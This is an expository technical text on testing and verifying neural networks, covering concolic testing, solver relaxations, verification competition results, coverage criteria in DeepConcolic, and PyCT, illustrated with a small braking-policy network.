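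Fixing the activation pattern makes a ReLU network linear, but many networks contain operations for which this doesn't work. The sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, is curved everywhere. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers, which compute scores $z_i$ by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns these scores into weights,

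$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the layer then multiplies the weights by further numbers that depend on the input. The constraints therefore contain exponentials, quotients and products of unknowns.

A solver can relax such an operation by enclosing it between straight lines. For $z$ between 0 and 1, $e^z$ lies above the line $1 + z$ and below the line $1 + 1.718z$. The upper line exceeds the curve by as much as 0.21, so spurious counterexamples can appear here too. Halving the interval and drawing a new upper line for each part reduces the largest gap to 0.07. Repeated halving makes the error arbitrarily small, but each round doubles the number of cases, and the solver may run out of time before it finds an answer.

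The tester can also fix the operation at its value in the concrete run, as DART did with expressions its solver could not handle. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang et al., 2025) does this with the exponentials in softmax. If $z$ was 0.5 in the run, the solver receives the constant 1.649 in place of $e^z$. The constraints stay simple, but they describe a network whose attention weights cannot change. The solver therefore misses failures that depend on such a change, and an answer of "no solution" proves nothing about the real network. As with DART, some of the inputs it proposes also do not behave as predicted.

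Solvers for non-linear arithmetic avoid both kinds of error in principle. If the constraints contain only sums and products, complete methods exist, but their worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If the constraints also contain exponentials, nobody knows whether a complete method exists. A network with thousands of neurons is far too large for these methods, so the leading verification tools use relaxation.

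The competition gives an idea of how much attention hinders verification tools. One set of problems uses two image-classifying transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of the 200 questions. Another tool, ACT, claimed to settle all 200, but a false claim would have been hard to detect because the designers had removed nearly every question for which they could find a counterexample. ACT gave wrong answers on two other sets, so its perfect score here deserves some suspicion.

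### Neurons that are almost always off

Many methods for testing networks rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. A ReLU that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, because its output stays at zero under any small change. If speed and distance are uniformly distributed, $h_2$ is on for only one input in 20,000. For all other inputs, the gradient is the same as if $h_2$ didn't exist.

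Sparsity inside the network may be unrelated to failures. A rarely active neuron may be harmless, or useful in an unusual situation that the policy handles well.

Linear constraints do not have this problem, which is why the tester could flip $h_2$ from a seed far away from its boundary.

### Failures that give no warning

A failure can also be sparse in the space of inputs. If the oracle returns only pass or fail, a near miss looks the same as a test that is nowhere near the failure. For example, if a program crashes at $x = 10$, a random test at $x = 9$ gives no sign that the crash is close. A network's output is a number, so a tester might hope to see it deteriorate as inputs get closer to the failure, but this doesn't always happen.

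The braking policy fails when its output $y$ drops to zero, but a search that follows the gradient towards smaller $y$ moves away from the failure. At the seed, $g = 0.6$ and $y = g - 0.1$, so the search lowers $g$. It stops at $g = 0.5$, the edge of the region where the policy has to brake, with $y = 0.4$. The failure is at a higher $g$, and $y$ rises to 0.89 at $g = 0.99$ before it begins to fall.

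Restarting from random points does not help much. Gradient descent reaches the failure only from inputs with $g$ above 0.99, which are 0.04% of the inputs on which the policy has to brake, so the search needs about 2,500 starts on average. Random sampling from the same set finds a failure about once in 8,200 draws. Since each start takes several runs, gradient descent saves few or no runs over random sampling.

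On many real networks, though, gradients work very well. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that looks for failures by projected gradient descent. It follows the gradient in small steps and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range. SuperSimple found all 662 failures on a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and 38 of 47 on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. SobolBox spreads test points evenly over the inputs and refines the most promising ones without using the network's internals. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu failures but only 203 of the 662 sentence-classifier failures, as one would expect from sampling with more inputs.

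The results were quite different on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems whose designers planted failures that gradient methods have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and its closest rival found 39. This is good evidence that failures can exist where gradient descent finds nothing, and that more thorough tools can still find them. It is weaker evidence about failures that arise naturally in training. The α,β-CROWN team also designed the benchmark. The results list only totals per tool, so some of the finds may come from better attacks rather than from solving constraints.

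### Branches that hardly matter

Suppose the braking policy had a third neuron, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5)$, with an output weight of 0.001. Turning it on or off would change $y$ by at most 0.0005, but a tester that flips neurons in order would still solve a linear programme to flip it. Real networks have thousands of neurons, and Hong and colleagues observe that a concolic tester easily spends its solver time on branches that are only weakly connected to the decision.

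One remedy is to rank the branches by influence using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output for a given seed. SHAP replaces the neuron's value with values from a background set of ordinary inputs, while also replacing different combinations of other neurons in the same layer, and averages the resulting changes in the output. The tester then starts with the branches whose neurons have the highest scores. In larger models, highly influential branches may come only after a long path condition, which makes the constraints slow to solve, so the ranking can also penalise long paths.

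On a small transformer, with one pixel to change and 15 minutes per image, trying branches in the order they appeared succeeded in 56% of searches. The ranking raised this to 60% and cut the median attack time by 51%. The gain is mostly in speed, as one would expect, because the ranking changes only the order in which the solver receives the constraints.

The ranking could work against a search for rare failures. In the braking policy, $h_2$ is zero on the seed and on almost every ordinary input. Replacing one zero with another changes nothing, so by Hong and colleagues' definition $h_2$ has an influence of exactly zero unless the background set includes an input with $g$ above 0.99. A background set of 1,000 uniformly drawn inputs has about a 5% chance of including one. The neuron that causes the failure would therefore usually be ranked last. This makes no difference with two neurons, but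 in a network with thousands, the search might never reach that neuron.

Hong and colleagues' measurements do not show how often this happens, because they searched for any change of label on ordinary images. They also compute their scores from the seed and keep them fixed for the whole search, even after it reaches inputs where other neurons are active.

### Rounding

A solver may analyze the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Two programs that run the same network may add a neuron's inputs in different orders and get slightly different sums.

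The braking policy magnifies rounding errors. Storing $g$ in 32 bits can shift it by about 0.00000003, and the steep slope near the failure turns this into a shift of about 0.000006 in $y$. Where the solver finds $y = 0$ exactly, this shift is enough to determine whether the vehicle brakes.

The organisers of the verification competition have faced this problem too. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the requirement as written while another found a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version. Since 2026, the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points,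 but the result no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference run also uses rounded numbers. The confirming run should therefore use the same software and hardware that the policy will use in service. Asking the solver for a margin, as in the braking example, protects a reported failure against rounding. It does not protect a proof that no failure exists, because the deployed network may fail at a point where it barely passes in exact arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, addresses this by including possible rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

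### How large a network solvers can handle

In 2018, Sun and colleagues described constraint-based methods as limited to networks with hundreds of neurons. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of 3,373 questions, many of them about much larger networks. The sets differ widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Time per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | about 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
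| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Six classifiers trained to be provably robust | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
| Two small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

These shares can't be used to rank types of network by difficulty, because the designers chose the questions differently for each type. They left out questions that a simple bound calculation could answer for the transformers and the 100-class networks, but deliberately included questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer in 1,000 seconds for the robust classifiers. The table does show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is.

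The size of the permitted input region is a better guide to how hard the search is. The questions about VGG16 concern small changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel. In such a small region, most neurons cannot switch between on and off, so the solver has few cases to consider. A rare failure may be far from any image the tester has, and a proof about the region around one image would not cover it.

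Solvers can check a network over a whole range of input values if it has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five. Another set of networks in the competition has two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and five tools solved all 32 of its verification problems over the full input range.

For policies that receive camera images, researchers can reduce the number of inputs by using a second network to generate the images. In one set of problems, the policy steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. With the two networks joined, the solver has four unknowns instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 questions. The answers hold only for images that the generator can produce, so they would miss a failure caused by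 something it was not trained to produce, such as an unusual shadow.

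## How does search guided by neuron coverage work?

A large network has too many activation patterns to try them all, so a concolic tester needs a rule for choosing which ones to aim for. In ordinary software, testers often use coverage for this. They list a program's statements or branches, add tests until most of them have run at least once, and report the share that ran. A coverage criterion for a network is a similar list, with neurons or groups of neurons in place of statements or branches.

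Sun and colleagues built DeepConcolic around this idea in 2018 and present it as the first concolic tester for neural networks. It is now mainly of historical interest. Much of the later work on coverage mutates existing inputs instead of using a solver, and Guo and colleagues list 36 such methods in their review of 89 papers on coverage-guided testing. DeepConcolic is still worth studying in detail because it shows what happens when a solver computes tests for a list of neurons rather than for a stated failure.

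### The loop

DeepConcolic takes a trained network, one or more seed inputs and a list of coverage requirements. A typical requirement states that the test suite contains an input for which some linear condition on the values inside the network holds. If $R$ is the list of requirements and $T$ the test suite, the coverage score is the share of requirements that the suite meets:

$$M(R, T) = \frac{|\{r \in R : T \text{ meets } r\}|}{|R|}.$$

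The suite initially contains only the seeds. The tool then repeats these steps:

1. Run the tests and cross off every requirement that they meet.
2. Rank the pairs of an existing test and an unmet requirement by how close the test comes to meeting the requirement, and pick the closest pair.
3. Solve for a new input that meets the requirement and is as near as possible to the chosen test.
4. Check that the new input is close to data with known labels, and if so add it to the suite.
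5. If the check fails, rank and solve again, until the requirement has used up its budget and counts as failed.

The loop ends when the suite has met every requirement or the tool has given up on those that remain.

The ranking in step 2 uses concrete runs. To switch on neuron $i$ in layer $k$, the tool picks the test $t$ with the largest value of $c_k\, u_{k,i}(t)$, where $u_{k,i}$ is the neuron's sum before the ReLU. This sum is always negative because no existing test switches the neuron on, so the largest value is the one nearest to zero. The factor $c_k$ puts the layers on a common scale. If the sums in one layer go down to −10 and those in the next layer to −100, a neuron at −2 in the later layer is closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in the earlier one. Sun and colleagues estimate the factors from a large sample of inputs.

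For the $L_\infty$ distance, step 3 solves the linear programme that flips one neuron and keeps the earlier layers as they were. The tool can also minimise the $L_0$ distance, which is the number of changed pixels. This distance is not linear, so the tool replaces the linear programme with a general optimisation method.

Step 4 uses a set $O$ of inputs whose labels the tester trusts, such as the training data. A new input $t'$ is valid if some $t \in O$ satisfies $\|t - t'\| \leq b$ for a chosen limit $b$. After the loop ends, a robustness oracle compares the label the network gives each test in the suite with the label it gives the nearest input in $O$. If the two labels differ, the test is an adversarial example.

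The oracle does not influence the search in DeepConcolic, unlike in DeepXplore, the 2017 tool that introduced neuron coverage. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepXplore follows gradients both to activate inactive neurons and to make one of several networks disagree with the others. DeepConcolic needs only one network, and the tester can change the oracle without changing the search, but the search does not favour inputs that the network gets wrong.

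### Four kinds of requirement

Neuron coverage has one requirement per hidden neuron, namely that some test switches it on:

$$\exists x: \; u_{k,i}(x) \geq 0.$$

DeepXplore used a stricter version that counted a neuron as active only if its output exceeded a threshold such as 0.5. In either version, a single test can meet many requirements because it usually activates a large part of the network.

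In the braking policy, the seed activates $h_1$, so neuron coverage starts at 50%. Flipping $h_2$ raises coverage to 100% and ends the search. The policy brakes on both tests, so the oracle reports no failure, although failures begin just beyond the second test.

Sign-sign coverage is an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which safety standards for aircraft and car software prescribe. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the override is off. MC/DC demands tests which show that each of the two conditions can change the decision on its own, for instance two tests that differ only in the pressure and lead to different decisions. In a network, a neuron plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. Let $a_{k,i}(x)$ be 1 if neuron $i$ in layer $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. For each pair of a neuron $i$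 in layer $k$ and a neuron $j$ in layer $k+1$, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_{k,i}(x_1) &\neq a_{k,i}(x_2), \\
a_{k+1,j}(x_1) &\neq a_{k+1,j}(x_2), \\
a_{k,l}(x_1) &= a_{k,l}(x_2) \quad \text{for all } l \neq i.
\end{aligned}
$$

There are 10,000 such requirements for two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons. The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect. Holding a program condition fixed at true or false removes its influence, but a neuron that stays on can still change its value. The decision neuron may flip because of that change rather than because of neuron $i$.

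Neuron boundary coverage asks for values outside the range that a neuron normally takes. Let $l_{k,i}$ and $h_{k,i}$ be a lower and an upper bound, usually the smallest and largest values seen on the training data. Each neuron then has two requirements:

$$\exists x: \; u_{k,i}(x) > h_{k,i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x: \; u_{k,i}(x) < l_{k,i}.$$

This may not find a rare failure, even though it requires behaviour that the training data never produced, because the solver returns the nearest input that qualifies. If the training data for the braking policy stopped at $g = 0.9$, an input just above 0.9 would exceed the upper bounds of both neurons, but the policy would still brake.

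Lipschitz coverage concerns how fast the output changes. A network is Lipschitz continuous with constant $c$ if, for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\|v(x_1) - v(x_2)\| \leq c\, \|x_1 - x_2\|,$$

where $v(x)$ is the vector of output values. (The formula in Sun and colleagues' paper has the index of the input layer, for which $c = 1$ would always be enough, so this must be a slip.) The tester divides the input space into small regions $X$ and requires, for each region, a pair of inputs that breaks the inequality:

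$$\exists x_1, x_2 \in X: \; \|v(x_1) - v(x_2)\| - c\, \|x_1 - x_2\| > 0.$$

Full coverage is often impossible because the network satisfies the inequality throughout some regions, so no pair there violates it. This is desirable, even though it lowers the coverage score.

Lipschitz coverage would suit the braking policy better than the other criteria do. Measured in $L_\infty$, the policy's output changes at most twice as fast as its input when $g$ is below 0.99, and up to 398 times as fast beyond that. A pair of inputs that breaks the inequality for $c = 10$ must therefore include an input from the corner where the policy fails. The tester still has to find that corner, and the slope is the same almost everywhere else.

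To find a pair, DeepConcolic starts from the centre of the region and searches for the input $x_1$ whose output differs most from the centre's. If the ratio of the two distances is still below $c$, it holds $x_1$ fixed and searches for a better partner $x_2$, then keeps alternating between the two. It uses compass search, which tries steps in a set of directions and keeps those that help. This method needs neither gradients nor constraints from inside the network, so the name "concolic" fits this part of the tool only loosely. Sun and colleagues justify the name by arguing that an optimisation algorithm, like a constraint solver, handles a whole set of test cases in one run.

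### High coverage and few adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on two image classifiers, one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They set a 12-hour limit and averaged the coverage results over at least ten runs. For neuron coverage, each run began with a single random image. They compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore's three modes, which change an image's lighting, cover part of it or black out small patches. Since DeepXplore needs several networks, they added two that come with it.

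On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached a neuron coverage of 97.6% with the $L_\infty$ distance and 95.9% with $L_0$, against 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85.0% with $L_\infty$ and 98.6% with $L_0$, against 78% to 83% for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished within seconds, so the comparison does not show which tool would cover more neurons in the same time. Starting from one image also favours DeepConcolic, because DeepXplore normally works from a larger set of inputs, as Sun and colleagues note.

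The share of adversarial examples varied far more than coverage did:

| Requirements | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | $L_\infty$ | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Neuron coverage | $L_0$ | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | $L_\infty$ | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | $L_\infty$ | 0.20% | 7.71% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | $L_0$ | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The two neuron-coverage runs on MNIST differ by less than two percentage points in coverage, but one has 26 times the share of adversarial examples. Boundary coverage remained limited, yet on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ it gave almost ten times the share of adversarial examples that neuron coverage did. These results make the coverage score hard to interpret by itself, though one tool on two datasets is not enough evidence to determine whether coverage predicts failures.

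Part of the variation comes from the set-up. An input counted as adversarial if it lay within 0.3 of a known image in $L_\infty$, on a scale from 0 to 1, or differed from it in at most 100 pixels. These limits are not equivalent, and 0.3 is generous for digits, where black and white gradually change places in some of the $L_\infty$ images. For sign-sign and boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues also started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage with $L_0$ because the optimisation took too long. They conclude that anyone who designs a coverage criterion should examine it with several distances.

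The low shares are expected because the solver looks for the smallest change that flips a neuron, and most neurons can flip without affecting the label. When a small change does affect the label, the resulting adversarial example can be very close to a known image. The closest ones differed by a single step of brightness (1/255) or in a single pixel.

The Lipschitz experiment used 50 images from each dataset, each with a region around it, and values of $c$ from 0.01 to 20. For comparison, Sun and colleagues drew up to a million random pairs of inputs per region. For one MNIST image they describe in detail, the highest ratio among the random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic found ratios up to 10.38. The optimiser beat random sampling because a random direction in a space of 784 pixels is seldom steep. Random sampling is a weak baseline, though, and Sun and colleagues did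 not compare their search with one that follows gradients. A high ratio shows that the output is sensitive at that point, but it is not in itself a failure, because the label may stay the same.

### What the solver costs

The DeepConcolic tutorial by Berthier and colleagues includes logs of short runs, which show how the time is spent. The main example is a medium-sized network that classifies small greyscale images of clothing. Its first ReLU layer has 21,632 neurons, and one random image activates 37.5% of them. Ten rounds with the linear programme took up to 15 minutes and raised coverage to 37.8%. Each round produced a valid test, but none of the tests was adversarial.

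Later layers take more computation, because the linear programme must describe every layer before them. The tutorial therefore stays in the first layer when using the free solver that comes with the tool. The search that changes individual pixels was much quicker. It ran 100 rounds over three layers in under a minute, raised coverage from 36.5% to 56.9%, and produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial.

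Sign-sign coverage was slower still. Each linear programme had over 100,000 constraints, and even with a commercial solver, ten rounds took up to 15 minutes and produced only three tests, with a coverage of 0.0034%. At that rate, full coverage would take up to ten months, if every requirement can be met. The tool also has a gradient-based search for a relaxed version, in which up to a chosen share of the condition neurons may change together. With that share set to 10%, ten rounds reached 1.4% coverage, again without finding an adversarial example.

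The tutorial's other example has the opposite problem. The network takes 561 measurements derived from a smartphone's motion sensors and decides whether the phone's owner is walking, sitting, lying down or doing one of three other activities. One random input covered 99.4% of the neurons, and three more tests covered the rest. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU being built into the network's layers. The tool therefore reads values only after the ReLU has set the negative ones to zero, and it counts all those neurons as on. They concede that a criterion based on activation patterns is unsuitable for this network.

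With the $L_\infty$ distance, the tool failed to complete coverage of the sensor network in all 100 attempts. According to the log, the linear programme has no solution, and Berthier and colleagues conclude that no input near the seed can switch on the missing neuron. That conclusion is too strong if the states of the earlier layers are fixed in the linear programme, as in the original method, because inputs that put those layers in other states are then excluded.

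The distance check can also accept sensor data that are physically impossible. Any combination of pixel values is a possible image, but a list of measurements can be impossible even if each number is close to a real one. The tutorial therefore adds a filter that compares a new input with its nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects it if it lies in a much emptier area than they do. Testers have to be careful when applying such a filter to a policy, because it may reject the sensor readings that cause a rare failure.

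### From neurons to hidden features

A single neuron seldom represents something recognisable. A curve in a digit, for instance, may appear as a joint change in many neurons. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) extended DeepConcolic to cover such joint changes, which they call hidden features.

They run the network on its training data, record the sums in each chosen layer, and look for a few directions that describe how these sums vary. One of their methods is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the sums vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In the braking policy, the sums of the two hidden neurons are $g$ and $g - 0.99$, which always rise and fall together, so one feature describes both.

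The next step divides the range of each feature into intervals. In the most useful version, two open-ended intervals cover values below and above those seen in training. The features then become nodes in a Bayesian network, with the intervals as their possible values. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable with a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In this network, each feature depends on the features in the previous layer. The tables record how often the test suite produces each interval, so the tests have rarely reached an interval whose probability is near zero.

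Feature coverage is the average share of intervals that the tests exercise often enough. If $V$ is the set of features, $I_f$ the set of intervals of feature $f$, and $\varepsilon$ a small threshold, then

$$\text{feature coverage} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{f \in V} \frac{|\{q \in I_f : P(q) \geq \varepsilon\}|}{|I_f|}.$$

The first measure is the counterpart of neuron coverage. The second, the counterpart of sign-sign coverage, checks whether the tests produce each interval together with each combination of intervals in the previous layer. The number of combinations grows quickly; for example, three features with five intervals each have 125.

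The loop stays almost the same. The tool picks a rarely exercised interval, finds the existing test whose feature value is closest to its edge, and solves for a nearby input whose feature value falls inside the interval. A principal component is a linear function of the sums, so the interval adds only two linear inequalities to the programme.

Berthier and colleagues tried this on small digit classifiers, with 360 runs of up to 100 rounds for each of the two measures. In the feature coverage runs, between 10% and 60% of rounds produced a new test, and coverage rose in steps with long plateaus. Test suites that grew more did not reach higher coverage. Most of the adversarial examples appeared in the first 30 to 40 rounds, and most came from runs that included the open-ended intervals. This somewhat supports targeting behaviour that the training data never produced, although for the braking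 policy the solver would again go to the harmless lower edge of an interval "above 0.9".

The main difficulty was that the solver's inputs often missed the interval they were meant to reach, and some ended up further from it than the test they started from. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when a few features represent many neurons. The constraints may also contribute, because as printed in the paper they require a neuron's output to be at least as large as the ReLU of its sum but do not stop it from being larger. The solver can therefore satisfy them with values that the real network never produces. Because misses are common, the tool keeps inputs that miss their target if they come closer than the test they started from. Forcing the other features to keep their old values brought the new inputs nearer to their targets overall, but hardly helped in a network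 with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that the method may never improve coverage.

The features can leave out much of a layer's variation. In the tutorial's clothing network, three features per layer captured 17% of the variation in the first ReLU layer, 19% in the second and 47% in the third. A hundred random images exercised 39 of the 45 intervals. Ten rounds with the linear programme produced five new tests but reached no new interval. The search that changes individual pixels reached four more intervals and found one adversarial example.

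### Is the neuron the right unit?

Guo and colleagues describe several newer criteria that try to identify which neurons matter to a decision, or which neurons influence which others, and then count only those. They contrast these with criteria that capture only "surface-level structural activation patterns". Neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage are of the second kind, because they record whether a neuron was on, but not what its activity represents or whether the decision depended on it.

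DeepConcolic's developers could reply that they made the same criticism, since their 2021 extension is based on the premise that hidden features, not neurons, carry the meaning in a network. They could add that the loop does not depend on neuron coverage, because DeepConcolic accepts any requirement that the tester can write as linear conditions. If another method identifies important neurons, the tool can use them as its list. A requirement about the causal structure of the whole network would be much harder to express this way.

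Targeting individual neurons also has advantages. With the activation pattern fixed, the constraints on a single ReLU are exact, so the solver's solution puts the neuron in the required state, apart from rounding. The extension lost some of this precision but used more meaningful targets. A list of important neurons can also omit the one that causes a rare failure. In the braking policy, for example, a ranking by influence would usually put $h_2$ last. Neuron coverage requires at least one test that switches on $h_2$, as it does for every other neuron, although that test misses the failure by 0.0045 in $g$.

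## How does search through the network's own code work?

A tester can also ignore the list of neurons and treat the network as an ordinary program, negating the branch conditions in its code as DART did. The program can include the requirement as a check, such as whether the braking policy brakes when it has to. The check adds a branch, so the search will try to find an input that fails it. The search for neuron coverage, by contrast, covered every neuron in this policy without finding the failure.

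### Two early forms

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translated a ReLU network into a program. Each neuron becomes a loop that adds up its weighted inputs, followed by an if-statement that returns either the sum or zero. They found that a standard concolic run on such a program was slow, and that even one unknown pixel could strain a solver, because the formulas are simple but very long. Their tool, DeepCheck, therefore stores each neuron's value with a list of coefficients that express that value in terms of the input pixels. When a ReLU outputs zero, its coefficients become zero too.

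To attack an image, DeepCheck leaves one pixel $X$ unknown and fixes all the others. Each hidden neuron adds a constraint, which is $B + CX > 0$ if the neuron was on in the original run and $B + CX \leq 0$ if it was off. Further constraints require the label to change. Because $X$ is the only unknown, each constraint sets an upper or lower limit on it, and the solver only has to check whether any value satisfies them all.

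Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten images of handwritten digits, one for each digit, and found at least one vulnerable pixel in each image. Some images had only one such pixel out of 784, and one image had 47. Checking pixels in reading order took up to 516 attempts to find the first vulnerable one. When DeepCheck ranked the pixels by coefficient times brightness, it took at most 21. However, the network was tiny, with about 8,200 parameters and 92% accuracy. DeepCheck also only finds failures with the same activation pattern as the seed, so it would find nothing on the braking policy.

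Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, searched for individual discrimination without using the model's code. Individual discrimination occurs when two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get different decisions. Their method starts from a person in the training data and uses LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single input. They build a small decision tree from LIME's results, and the person's path down the tree, for instance "under 25 and asking for a large loan", replaces the path condition. The tool negates one of the conditions on that path, and a solver produces a new person who fits the changed path. The tool then runs the real model on that person with every possible value of the protected attributes to see whether the decision changes.

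Over 12 combinations of dataset and attribute, an average of 30.3% of Agarwal and colleagues' tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% for THEMIS, a tool that draws people at random. But nearly all of these finds came from varying cases where their tool had already found discrimination. The search for new paths produced 4 of 3,638 finds, partly because it had the lowest priority. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training data are better than this undirected search for finding a first case. When failures are rare, finding the first case is the hard part. They tested only logistic regression models, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold and have no hidden neurons.

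*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) later called the method inefficient on complex deep learning systems and attributed this to the solver. But the many model runs behind each LIME explanation may well take more computation, because a path through a decision tree only sets limits on individual attributes, and such constraints are among the easiest to solve.

### How PyCT follows a program

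Most recent work of this kind uses PyCT, a 2021 concolic tester for Python programs. PyCT replaces chosen inputs with objects that hold both a concrete value and a symbolic expression. If the vehicle's speed enters the braking policy as the pair $(0.8,\ s)$ and its distance as $(0.2,\ d)$, subtracting the distance from the speed gives $(0.6,\ s - d)$. When the program reaches an if-statement, Python calls a method of the object to check whether the condition is true. PyCT's version of this method also records the condition, as Chen, Hong and Yu explain in *Concolixir* (2026).

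Suppose that a run satisfies the conditions $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m$ in this order. For each $i$, PyCT puts the formula

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge \varphi_{i-1} \wedge \neg\varphi_i$$

into a queue, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". It then works through the queue with the solver, and each run on a new input adds further formulas. A tree of all the paths so far prevents it from exploring the same branch twice.

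The braking policy and its requirement make a short program:

```
check(s, d):
    g = s - d
    h1 = g if g > 0 else 0
    h2 = g - 0.99 if g > 0.99 else 0
    y = h1 - 200*h2 - 0.1
    if g >= 0.5:
        if y <= 0:
            failure
```

The seed, with $g = 0.6$, goes through four conditions. PyCT's queue then contains these formulas:

1. $g \leq 0$
2. $g > 0$ and $g > 0.99$
3. $0 < g \leq 0.99$ and $g < 0.5$
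4. $0.5 \leq g \leq 0.99$ and $g - 0.1 \leq 0$

The first formula leads to a harmless run in which the policy does not have to brake. The second leads to an input with $g$ above 0.99, which may already be a failure. If it is not, the run adds a new formula to the queue, $g > 0.99$ and $197.9 - 199g \leq 0$, whose solutions are exactly the failures. The third formula leads to another harmless run, and the fourth has no solution. If PyCT works through the queue in order, it finds the failure on the fifth run at the latest.

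The result depends on which inputs the tester makes symbolic and what the tester asks for. If only the speed is symbolic and the distance stays at 0.2, $g$ cannot exceed 0.8, so the search cannot find the failure. If the tester had asked only for an input that changes the decision, PyCT would have stopped at the first formula, where the vehicle does not brake and does not need to.

### Branches that exist only in the code

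Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, extended PyCT to decimal numbers and many kinds of network layer, including recurrent ones, which read a sequence step by step. The functions they added include tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Their code for tanh has several branches, although the mathematical function has none. The code tests whether the argument is zero, then whether it is at least 3 (where tanh is already above 0.995), then whether it is at most −3, and so on.

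In the worked example, a small recurrent network reads four numbers, only one of which is symbolic. That input, $x$, starts at $-0.8$, so the argument of the first tanh is $1.028 + 0.1x = 0.948$. The first formula in the queue requires this argument to be exactly zero, and the solver returns $x = -10.28$. The network's score for the original class falls from 0.681 to 0.552, but the class stays the same, and PyCT goes on to the next formula. The search tried zero because a programmer had written an if-statement for that value, although nothing special happens to the network there.

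Testers also have to rewrite the network with Python's own lists and loops so that PyCT can follow it. Neural networks usually run on fast numerical libraries, and a library call may take one of PyCT's paired objects and return an ordinary number. The symbolic expression is then lost, and PyCT can't negate any later branch that depends on it. The rewritten network runs much more slowly than one that uses these libraries.

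### Attention in plain Python

Hong and colleagues did this for transformers. An attention layer computes three vectors for each position in its input, called query, key and value. The score of position $u$ for position $t$ is the product of $t$'s query with $u$'s key, summed over the $d_k$ components of these vectors and scaled:

$$S[t,u] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j Q[t,j]\, K[u,j].$$

Softmax turns the scores in row $t$ into weights, and the output for position $t$ is the weighted sum of all the values.

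Before taking exponentials, programmers subtract the largest score in each row from every score in that row, which keeps the numbers from becoming too large for the computer. A loop finds the largest score by checking whether each score is larger than the largest so far, and most of the branches that PyCT records in attention come from this comparison. The exponentials use only concrete values, so the solver treats the attention weights as constants.

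The toy example has two positions, each with a single number. The seed input is (2, 1). The first number is symbolic, so it is represented by the pair $(2,\ v)$, which holds its concrete value and its symbol. Up to a common factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$, the chosen weights give scores of $3(v+1)^2$ and $6(v+1)$ in the first row, and $6(v+1)$ and 12 in the second.

At $v = 2$, the first entry is larger in both rows. PyCT can try to reverse the comparison in either row. Reversing the first requires $6(v+1) > 3(v+1)^2$, so $-1 < v < 1$. Reversing the second requires $12 > 6(v+1)$, so $v < 1$. In this second case, the formula also keeps the outcome of the first row's comparison, which leaves $v \leq -1$, and the solver returns $v = -3$. PyCT runs the network on (−3, 1), and the predicted class changes from 9 to 8.

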